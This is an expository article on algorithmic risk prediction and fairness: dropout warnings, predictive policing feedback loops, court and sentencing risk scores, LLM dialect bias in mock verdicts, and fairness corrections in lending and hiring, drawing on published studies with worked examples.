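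Although teachers' grades widened one gap compared with ordinary exams, the same evaluation found that they slightly narrowed the gap between students at schools in the most deprived areas and students elsewhere. Ofqual suggests that these schools may have had lower results to begin with, leaving teachers more room to be optimistic.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which predicted whether middle school students would finish high school on time. By 2015, about half of US public schools had such a system. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of the state's data.

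The system used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, race, family income and school size, to estimate each student's chance of graduating on time. It then labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. About 11% of students got the high-risk label, and the state recommended that schools attend to them first.

The labels helped predict who would graduate on time. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk did so, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. In about 80% of pairs made up of one student who graduated on time and one who didn't, the system gave the on-time graduate the better score.

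Schools hope a dropout warning will prompt help that prevents the dropout, which would be the opposite of behavioural confirmation. Perdomo and colleagues tested whether this happened by comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These students were almost identical apart from the label, so any difference in graduation should have come from how schools responded to the label.

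They estimated that the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have had no effect.

Comparing neighbouring students could also make the system look better than it was, because the comparison can't distinguish extra help from help that another student lost. Suppose a counselor has time to help one of two similar students, and help raises a student's chance of graduating from 80% to 85%. If only one has the high-risk label, the counselor helps that one, and the comparison shows a benefit of 5 percentage points. Without the labels, the counselor would still have helped one of them, and the same number of students would have graduated on average.

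Schools may not have known what to do with the warnings. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave them no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what help students received. Other early warning systems have had similarly modest results. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 73 schools in the Midwest, where using one for a year slightly reduced chronic absence but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

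#### More accurate, but further back in the line

Wisconsin's scores were more accurate for non-White students than for White students, but this put non-White students at a disadvantage. The scores understated everyone's chance of graduating, especially that of White students. Among students whose actual chance was 80%, White students scored about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.60.

Both scores are below the state's cutoff of 0.785, so both groups would usually get the high-risk label. But a counselor who began with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, even though the two groups needed help equally. Students with disabilities and students from low-income families were at a similar disadvantage. Perdomo and colleagues couldn't tell whether this had widened graduation gaps. An auditor who checked only whether the scores were less accurate for minorities would have found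 no problem.

#### Looking at the school instead of the student

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about each student's school and district, such as school size and average test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% whom each model ranked as most at risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the full model's group and 68% in the school-based model's group.

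The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that this would have made little difference to how many students graduated after getting help. If help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, and each model picks about 4,400 students, then about 220 more would graduate whichever model the state used.

The argument depends on the assumption that help works equally well for every student who isn't already almost certain to graduate. Individual scores are worth having if help works best for the students least likely to graduate. If it works best for those who would only just miss graduating, the school-based list could be better, because the students on it have higher test scores and attendance.

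School data predict graduation so well in Wisconsin because its districts are heavily segregated by income. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. In those five, more than two-thirds of students are Black or Hispanic and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Among students at the same school, race, gender and test scores are only weakly related to graduation. The state could therefore find most of the students who needed help by identifying struggling schools. It could also use schoolwide remedies, such as smaller classes or better facilities.

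The school-based list overlooks struggling students at successful schools. About 10% of the students in the test were missing from it even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues argue that these students attend better-resourced schools, where staff are more likely to have time for them. They also warn that the result may not hold in places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

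England's algorithm also judged students by their schools, so a strong student at a struggling school could lose a grade because of the school's record. In Wisconsin, the same kind of record would bring the school more money or staff. Group information did harm when it replaced evidence about what a student could do, but it looks much more useful for deciding where to send help.

Wisconsin no longer produces the scores. In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told districts it was pausing the system while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of schools and students.

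### Predicting who will succeed at college

Universities still make similar predictions, and Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (2025) describes this as one of the most common uses of AI in higher education. Universities use the predictions to inform decisions and choose which students to support.

In *Inside the black box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) used federal data on more than 15,200 students and found that predictive models are less accurate at forecasting success for students from racially minoritized groups. According to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Algorithmic bias continues to impact minoritized students*, the models wrongly predicted failure for 19% of Black students and 21% of Latino students. Gándara and colleagues explain that a model with access to race, gender or income will often predict worse results for disadvantaged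 groups because it extrapolates from earlier students' results.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on how a university uses it. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a capable Black applicant will fail. If the university uses the prediction for admissions, she may lose her place. If it uses the prediction to assign tutors, she gets help she may not need, and the university bears more of the loss than she does. If an adviser uses it to steer her towards an easier degree, she may never take the courses in which she would have proved it wrong, and her record will seem to confirm the prediction.

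Overestimating students' chances of success can also harm them when the prediction determines who gets help. In Wisconsin, non-White students lost priority because their scores were higher than those of White students at equal risk. A university that corrected its model to be more optimistic about Black students might therefore admit more of them but offer fewer of them support. One can't judge which effect matters more from an error rate without also knowing what decision follows from the prediction.

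Gándara and colleagues found that common technical corrections were generally ineffective at removing racial disparities. Brookings reports that corrections built into a model's training work better than changing the data beforehand, but that no single method eliminates the disparities. In AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), Gándara recommends teaching the staff who use these predictions about possible bias, so that they can put a student's score in context. That gives staff more discretion, which could correct some errors and introduce others.

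## Policing and courts: risk scores that shape their own data

A crime prediction can look accurate because police send extra patrols to the area and find offences they would otherwise have missed. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data it later learns from. Arrest records also affect the scores that judges see when setting bail or sentencing, so heavier patrols in a district can put its residents at a disadvantage in court.

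### How patrols create the records that attract patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of colored balls. A city has one police officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes in. A district with 60% of the recorded crime therefore gets 60% of the patrols on average.

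Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but A starts with 60 records and B with 40. The officer visits A 60% of the time, so A produces about 60% of the new records, and its expected share stays at 60%. Nothing in the process corrects it towards 50%. The actual share varies by chance at first, but each new record changes it less as the total grows, and it eventually settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about urn models that gives the probability of each final split from the starting numbers alone.

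| Starting records in A and B | A's average long-run share of patrols | Range in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 3% to 98% |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 30% to 86% |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 600 and 400 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

More data makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. With 600 records against 400, A will almost certainly keep getting about 60% of the patrols, although it has only half the crime.

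The outcome is more extreme if crime rates differ slightly. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, so B has 52.4% of the crime. If patrols start out evenly split, B produces 52.4% of the new records. That brings B more patrols, which produce more records, so B's share of patrols grows past 52.4% and, in the long run, reaches 100%.

Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in one district, though. If each district starts with 100 records and we ignore chance, B has 56% of the records by the time A has 1,000, and only 67% by the time A has 100,000. Patrols concentrate much faster if the crime rates are further apart or if the software discards old records.

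### Oakland in simulation, Los Angeles in the field

PredPol, a program once used in Los Angeles and other US cities, discarded old records. It treated crimes like earthquakes, which tend to have aftershocks, so each recorded crime raised the predicted rate in the same area for a while. Police went to the areas with the highest predictions.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They gave it police records from 2010 and had it choose places to patrol in 2011. They used health survey data to estimate where drug users lived. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across racial groups, but police had recorded most drug crime in a few largely non-White and low-income areas. The algorithm kept choosing those areas, so Black residents would have faced targeted patrols at about twice the rate of White residents. When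 Lum and Isaac assumed patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% wherever they went, the algorithm predicted even more crime in the same places.

Some readers objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data were crime reports too, in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked. The distinction probably matters little for drug offences, because they seldom have a victim who calls the police.

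Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model on the Oakland data. The busiest district started with 609 recorded incidents and a randomly chosen district with 7, a ratio of 87 to 1, although estimated drug use there was only 1.6 times as high. Their simulations removed 1% of the records each day. The table shows the busiest district's long-run share of patrols when patrols are divided between it and one other district. The figures for mixed data come from applying their formula.

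| What the system learns from | Against the second-busiest district | Against the randomly chosen district |
|---|---|---|
| Actual drug use, as estimated | 57% | 61% |
| Only crimes that patrols find | 100% | 100% |
| Patrols and residents' reports, weighted equally | 60% | 66% |

Residents' reports help because they come from both districts every day, wherever the officer is. But these figures are based on the assumption that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes.

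#### Throwing some of the records away

Ensign and colleagues correct the data by discarding a larger share of the records from places that get more patrols. Suppose the officer goes to A on 90 days out of 100 and to B on the other 10, and finds a crime on 20% of visits to either district. That produces 18 records in A and 2 in B. The police then discard each A record with a probability of 90% and each B record with a probability of 10%, which leaves an average of 1.8 from each. The system can now learn that the districts have equal crime. Police can do this without changing the prediction software, because they only filter its input. When Ensign and colleagues tried it with PredPol, the predictions were still noisy but varied around the right split.

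The correction removes the effect of where police go, but it assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. If crime is equal in both areas but officers record twice as many offences per visit in A because they stop more people there, the corrected system will send two-thirds of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime doesn't track actual crime.

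#### A trial that found no added bias

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, reported a randomised trial with the Los Angeles police. On randomly chosen days, officers got maps of likely crime locations from an algorithm, and on other days they got maps from human crime analysts. The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but not after adjusting for the higher crime there. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded the predictive policing company PredPol, so they had an interest in the result, though the random assignment makes their finding harder to dismiss.

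The trial is consistent with the Oakland simulation. Human analysts also work from police records, so any bias in those records would affect both kinds of map. The trial also concerned burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report, so the data depend less on where police patrol and the feedback loop is weaker. The trial is good evidence that replacing analysts with an algorithm didn't make arrests in Los Angeles more biased in the short term, but it can't show whether either method was fair, or what happens after an algorithm learns for years from patrols it directed.

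Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company behind it, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

### Scoring people by their associates

In late 2013, a Chicago police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. According to Lum and Isaac, McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on an early version of the Strategic Subject List, which was meant to predict who would shoot someone or be shot.

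That version relied heavily on co-arrests. People ranked higher if police had arrested them with someone who later became a homicide victim, or if they were one step further removed. This had some basis, since shootings cluster among people who know each other. But police records of who knows whom also depend on whom the police arrest.

Suppose two men with clean records each have ten friends, and every friend has committed two minor offences. Police make arrests for 10% of such offences in the first man's neighbourhood and 30% in the second man's. On average, about two of the first man's friends will have an arrest record, compared with about five of the second man's. A score that adds a point for each of these friends will rate the second man as riskier, although the two groups have behaved the same way.

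Network data can also spread the effect of a single arrest. If a risk score adds a point for each arrest among a person's friends, one arrest raises the scores of all the arrested person's friends. Because people tend to have friends from their own group, arrests in a group that police already watch more closely mostly raise scores within that group. Deleting race from the data would not prevent this, and a person's score could rise however well they behaved.

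#### What the list achieved

The police used the list to choose people for home visits, where officers and outreach workers warned them and offered help. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, the scores also appeared in arrest records and helped police choose whom to arrest.

When the program ended, the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, cited a RAND Corporation study that had found it ineffective. The study compared the 426 people on the 2013 list with similar people who weren't on it. Being on the list made no detectable difference to the risk of being shot or killed, but people on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to find suspects, in which case the list led to some of the arrests that would make it look accurate.

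Later versions covered far more people and depended less on their associates. The version the city published scored people from 0 to 500 using eight facts, including age at the latest arrest, previous arrests for violence or drugs, and how often the person had been shot. Filter, an online magazine, reports that one version included 398,684 people and that the police officially ended the program on November 1, 2019.

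Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed the list soon afterwards in *The Chicago Police Department's Former Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The office noted that the police had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the list and its successor. Its concerns included unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and harm to people whose arrests had not led to a conviction.

### Why a score can't be equally fair in every way

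Courts use similar scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. Equal error rates usually conflict with another fairness test, equal calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Suppose a court labels 100 greens and 100 yellows as high or low risk and then counts how many the police rearrest.

| | Greens | Yellows |
|---|---|---|
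| High risk, rearrested | 15 | 30 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 10 | 20 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 15 | 10 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 60 | 40 |
| **Rearrest rate among high-risk people** | 15/25 = 60% | 30/50 = 60% |
| **Rearrest rate among low-risk people** | 15/75 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |
| **False positive rate** | 10/70 = 14% | 20/60 = 33% |
| **False negative rate** | 15/30 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% |

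The labels are equally calibrated, because "high risk" means a 60% chance of rearrest in both groups. But among people who are not rearrested, yellows are more than twice as likely as greens to get the high-risk label.

The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning how often police rearrest members of each group overall. Here the base rate is 30% for greens and 40% for yellows. If *p* is a group's base rate, *v* is the share of high-risk labels that prove correct and *m* is the false negative rate, then the false positive rate is

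*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, *f* must also differ, unless the high-risk label is never wrong. This conflict became a public argument in 2016, when ProPublica journalists criticised the error rates of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and its developer replied that the score was equally reliable for Black and White defendants.

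The difference in base rates may come from policing. Suppose half of each group commits another offence, but police catch 60% of the greens who do and 80% of the yellows. The rearrest rates will then be 30% and 40%, as in the table, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. A score that accurately predicts rearrest would rate yellows as more dangerous on average, and neither fairness test would reveal the error, because both use the same arrest records.

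An arrest could directly raise a defendant's risk score under Kentucky's old pretrial system. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the 12 questions that officials used from 2011 to 2013. Defendants got 2 points for earlier misdemeanor convictions, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, 2 for lacking a verified local address of at least a year, and 7 for facing a new charge while another case was pending. Someone with all of these had 13 points, the top of the moderate range, and one more point for having no verified means of support would have made the person high risk. The pending case added half the points needed for a high-risk rating, even though no court had yet decided whether the person was guilty in that case.

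### What judges do with the scores

Judges usually make the final decision, so the effect of a score depends on whether they follow it. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The scoring method did not change, and judges could already see each defendant's risk level. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses this policy change to measure the effect of the recommendation itself.

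Before the recommendation was introduced, about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail, with little difference between Black and White defendants. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants were then 9.3 points less likely than White defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average.

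Most of this gap came from differences between judges, and such a gap can arise even if every judge treats all groups alike. Suppose two judges each let 30% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoid money bail. After the recommendation, one raises that rate to 50% for greens and yellows alike, and the other changes nothing. If 80% of greens but only 20% of yellows appear before the judge who changed, the overall rate rises to 46% for greens and 34% for yellows. Albright found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

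It is uncertain why they responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime, and that this protection may be weaker in racially mixed places. But the link between judges' responses and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for whether a county was rural. In a 2025 revision, Albright focuses on the overall effect and estimates that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases.

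#### Virginia's sentencing scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges paid attention to the scores but often overrode them. Defendants who just qualified as low risk got sentences about 23% shorter than those who just missed the cutoff. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of the people the system recommended for an alternative sentence.

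Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed the statewide racial gap in sentences, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase. But the gap grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit, Black defendants in those courts became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than comparable White defendants, and their sentences became 17% longer.

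This happened partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was White. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares defendants with the same score, the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines and the same judge. Sentences for Black defendants were still about 12% longer. That comparison can't show that the scores caused the difference, because judges may have sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the scores existed.

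Judges also helped young defendants by overriding the scores. Age counted heavily in the calculation, so young defendants tended to score high. If judges had always followed the recommendations, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points, because judges were reluctant to lock up young people. Forcing judges to follow the scores would have removed one source of racial disparity but put many more young people in prison or jail.

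The scores were also weak predictors. Given one person who later reoffended and one who didn't, Virginia's score ranked the reoffender as riskier only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model with much more data, including race, and it scored just 59%. Wisconsin's dropout system scored about 80% on the equivalent test. Judges may not lose much accuracy by overriding Virginia's score, but that doesn't excuse overriding it more often for one race than another.

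Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Low-risk offenders spent less time in jail after judges saw the AI's recommendations, but judges still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

An experiment suggests that risk scores can reverse how judges treat a group. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making* summarises a study in which 340 judges read about a hypothetical defendant. The researchers varied only whether the defendant was rich or poor and whether the judge saw risk information. Seeing the risk information made judges less likely to incarcerate the rich defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. The cases were imaginary, but assignment was random, so the information clearly caused the change.

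### Where courts use scores now

Chicago's list and PredPol are gone, but risk scores remain common in US courts. Albright's 2025 revision cites a 2020 survey by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which found that every state used some kind of algorithm in its criminal justice system. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the most widely used pretrial tools, adds up points for nine risk factors. Kentucky adopted it in 2013 to replace the score Albright studied.

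Stevenson and Doleac list 27 states that use risk scores in sentencing in some form, and six more where at least one county uses or permits them. Some of their sources are over a decade old, so a few of those states may have stopped using the scores. The list also combines very different practices, since a score that a judge may consider is much less powerful than one built into sentencing guidelines.

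Governments can also change who goes free by altering the recommendations attached to a score. Albright cites Hausman (2024) on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates halved after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the removal may not explain the whole drop. In Kentucky, *House Bill 327* (2026), which went to the House Judiciary Committee in January, would limit money bail to certain high-risk defendants. Such a law would make the line between moderate and high risk even more important.

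### Language models and dialect

An LLM can judge a defendant without a formal score. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several models short texts in either African American English or standard American English, said each was a statement by someone on trial, and asked for a verdict. The texts contained nothing about the crime. The models convicted speakers of African American English about 69% of the time and speakers of standard English about 62% of the time. When the researchers described the defendant as guilty of murder and asked for a sentence of life in prison or death, the models chose death for about 28% of speakers of African American English and 23% of speakers of standard English.

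Training the models on human feedback made them describe Black people more favorably when a prompt mentioned race, but their responses to dialect stayed negative. A court that tested a model only by changing the defendant's stated race could therefore miss the dialect bias.

The experiment tested older models, including GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones may behave differently. It also asked for verdicts without evidence, which no real court would do, and a detailed case file might leave less room for dialect to matter. The experiment is therefore better evidence that dialect can influence a model's judgement than of how large the effect would be in a real case.

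An LLM can affect a case without deciding it. Some US police departments use LLMs to draft incident reports from body-camera audio, which puts a suspect's speech into the prompt. If the suspect's dialect changes how the draft describes them and the officer doesn't correct the description, it becomes part of the record that prosecutors and judges read.

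## Corrections that take group dynamics into account

An officer can correct a biased draft before it enters the record, but the next draft will have the same problem. More lasting corrections change whom a system selects, what it learns from, or what people expect of one another. These corrections can backfire if their designers misjudge how people will respond.

### When equal selection rates hurt the group they should help

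A bank could close a gap in lending by approving the same share of each group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that this can leave the disadvantaged group worse off, because defaulting lowers borrowers' credit scores.

In one credit example, repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank makes money only on people whose chance of repayment is above 80%. It turns down people whose chance is between two-thirds and 80%, although a loan would usually help them.

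Suppose yellows are 10% of applicants and the bank earns 1 from each repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Share of greens | Share of yellows | Bank's average profit per loan | Average change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 10% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 0% | 20% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 50% | 30% | 70% | −1.5 | −37.5 |

Without any rule, the bank lends to 70% of greens and 10% of yellows, and the average score among all yellows rises by 5.25 points. If it also lent to the yellows in the middle row, the rise would be 6.75 points. But if it has to approve equal shares of both groups, its cheapest option is to keep lending to 70% of greens and raise the yellows' rate to 70%. Four in ten yellows then get a loan they have only a 50% chance of repaying, and the yellows' average score falls by 8.25 points.

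The outcome depends on the yellows' share of applicants. Because there are so few yellows, the bank would rather lose money on them than give up profitable loans to greens. If yellows were between 25% and 50% of applicants, the bank would do better to approve 30% of each group, and the yellows' average score would rise. Liu and colleagues proved more generally that a disadvantaged group is more likely to get too many loans when it is small.

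One study used 301,536 real credit scores from 2003 to simulate lending and its effects on borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit from a repaid loan, approving the same share of applicants from each racial group lowered Black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times that profit, the average didn't fall, because the bank was so cautious that the extra loans still went to people likely to repay. Approving the same share of the people in each group who would repay caused no decline in either case, though it can in theory.

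The model covers a single round and assumes that rejection doesn't harm a person's score. Equal rates also look better if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay. Liu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the loans that most raise that group's average score while keeping lost profit within a limit. In the example, a bank willing to give up 0.1 in profit per yellow applicant would lend to everyone in the middle row and nobody in the bottom one. The bank would need a good forecast of how loans affect people, which it may not have.

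### After the first round

Longer simulations reach different conclusions. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), which simulated many rounds of lending, the advantaged group prospered and the disadvantaged group stagnated when the lender followed no fairness rule. Equal selection rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group, but both groups eventually did better. *FairSense* (2025), by contrast, describes how a system can approve equal shares at launch, only for defaults to gradually lower the disadvantaged group's scores. It proposes simulating a system under many assumptions before deployment to find which ones cause problems.

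Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, examined when a fairer policy ends up better for the lender too. If a bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, lending to an applicant with a 78% chance of repaying loses 0.10 on average. But if repaying would raise her chance of repaying the next loan to 88%, that loan would be worth 0.40 to the bank. The bank can turn her down next time if she defaults, so the chance of a second loan is worth 0.31 on average. This more than covers the expected loss on the first loan, but a bank that considers one loan at a time would miss it.

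Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, under conditions like these, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could do at least as well with a fairer policy. The result is strongest for policies that help the worse-off group without rejecting more people from the better-off group. If a policy closes the gap partly by rejecting more people from the better-off group, the lender's gains from one group must outweigh its losses from the other.

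A lender's gain doesn't prove that borrowers gained. A lender that measures success by the accuracy of its decisions can benefit from defaults, because someone whose score has fallen sharply is easy to classify correctly next time. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) avoids this problem by studying policies that prioritize raising people's scores, and proves that these policies keep the long-term price of fairness low.

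### A temporary rule at the start of a career

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) proposed requiring firms to hire the same share of each group for entry-level skilled jobs. Firms could then make later hiring and promotion decisions freely, based on individual work records.

In their model, both groups have the same range of ability. But education is harder to get for members of a group where fewer people do well at work, for example because they have less help from those around them. Suppose the groups are the same size, ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and firms hire 30% of all workers. If firms require the same education from everyone, greens with an ability above 60 can get it, but only yellows above 80 can. Firms then hire 40% of greens and 20% of yellows. They turn away a yellow with an ability of 75 and hire a green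 with an ability of 65.

Under the entry rule, firms set a lower education requirement for yellows and hire everyone in both groups with ability above 70. More yellows then do well at work, which makes education cheaper for the next generation of yellows. As the two groups' education costs converge, so do their requirements, and firms would eventually hire equal shares of both groups even without the rule.

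Hu and Chen proved that their model settles at equality between the groups. If employers can absorb more skilled workers without lowering wages, yellow workers end up better off than under group-blind hiring, and green workers end up no worse off. Coate and Loury showed that a quota can discourage training, but workers in Hu and Chen's model still have to meet an education requirement and then build a good record to get later jobs.

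This result is theoretical and doesn't draw on data from real employers. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) also gives reason to doubt that a temporary rule would be enough. In its models, groups that have reached parity can become unequal again by chance. If people also benefit from belonging to a group that is already doing well, the gap quickly becomes persistent and can shut one group out completely. A government that withdrew the entry rule would therefore have to keep checking for new gaps.

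### Which members of the group benefit

A rule about selection rates determines how many people from each group are selected, but not which ones. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, studied this with 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. They removed names, titles and pronouns, then trained models to predict each person's occupation from the remaining text. Recruiting tools do something similar when they search the web for candidates.

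The researchers then trained a separate model to estimate, from wording alone, whether a biography had used "she" or "he". Among women in male-dominated occupations, the occupation models tended to give higher scores to those whose biographies read more like men's. This tendency was stronger in occupations with fewer women. In one set of models, the correlation between an occupation's gender balance and the models' tendency to score masculine or feminine wording higher was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. It fell to 0.60 when the researchers ignored words relevant to the job.

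The most common correction lowers the threshold for one group until the rates match. It closed the gap between how often the models recognised women and men in the same occupation, but the correlation stayed at 0.85. Lowering the threshold for women lets in the next women on the list without changing their order, so a woman whose biography reads like a man's still ranks ahead of an equally qualified woman whose biography doesn't. The correction doesn't create this preference, but it can hide it from anyone who checks only the group rates.

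Another method trains the model so that its predictions don't reveal a person's gender. This reduced the correlation to 0.55, but a gap of about 15 percentage points remained between the rates for women and men. The method also requires retraining the model, while changing a threshold takes little effort.

Corrections applied after scoring are already in wide use. LinkedIn, which has more than 600 million users, reorders its candidate recommendations to reflect the demographic mix of the candidate pool, according to Cheng and colleagues. They didn't test LinkedIn's system, but a method that keeps the order within each group will also keep any bias in that order.

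### A bonus for uncertainty

An employer that avoids a group after a few bad results could explore by adding a bonus to each group's estimated success rate. A group's bonus shrinks as the employer hires more people from that group.

The firm that stopped hiring yellows after its first yellow hire failed was stuck with an estimate of 0.33 for them. Suppose it adds a bonus to each group's estimate, equal to 1 divided by the square root of the number of hires from that group. Yellows, with one hire, score 0.33 + 1 = 1.33. After five successful green hires, greens score 0.86 + 0.45 = 1.31, so the firm hires another yellow. If yellows are as good as greens, the firm will probably find out.

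In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built a CV-screening algorithm on this principle, using records from a Fortune 500 company that was choosing people to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The algorithm gives larger score bonuses to applicants whose combination of education, work history and demographic traits is rare in the data. They compared it with the company's recruiters and with a standard model that picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired.

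| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The bonus lowered hiring success by 5 percentage points compared with the standard model, but both models did far better than the recruiters. The company could therefore have interviewed more Black and Hispanic applicants while filling its jobs with fewer interviews. The model with the bonus also chose better candidates than a standard model with quotas for each group.

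Li and colleagues tested this algorithm only on past records, so they had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done, using the results of similar applicants who were interviewed. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that weren't in the data. However, the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. This suggests the recruiters weren't spotting much that the data missed.

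Hiring also depends on the company's own judgement, so the estimates would share any bias in its interviews. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among those 296, people the algorithms favored seemed to do at least as well at work as people recruiters favored.

A more basic problem is that these methods usually assume today's decisions don't change who applies tomorrow, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. A bonus used by one employer therefore wouldn't help much where yellows train less because they expect rejection, as in Coate and Loury's model.

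### Lotteries, different models and separate records

A bonus helps an employer learn, but it may not help an applicant whom ten employers reject for the same reason. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* for lotteries in which a higher score improves a person's chance of selection but doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose ten employers share a model and each can interview two of the same four applicants, who score 80, 79, 78 and 77. If every employer picks the top two, the other two never get an interview. If each employer instead draws two names at random, each applicant has a 50% chance of an interview with any given employer and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting no interviews at all. The average score of the interviewees falls from 79.5 to 78.5.

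A weighted lottery lowers the employer's success rate much more when applicants differ more. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of doing the job well and the other has a 20% chance. A lottery weighted by these figures picks the stronger applicant 80% of the time, so the success rate falls from 80% to 68%. An employer that cares mainly about performance would therefore hold lotteries only among applicants with similar scores.

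Jain and colleagues want to go further, drawing on the philosopher John Broome, who argued that if two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, fairness requires giving each a chance. If one patient's claim becomes slightly stronger, it seems implausible that the other's chance should drop to zero. Jain and colleagues add that a model's scores are only estimates of how strong people's claims are. In one standard census dataset, 95% of people share their recorded features with both a high earner and a low earner, so no model could reliably tell from those features which they are.

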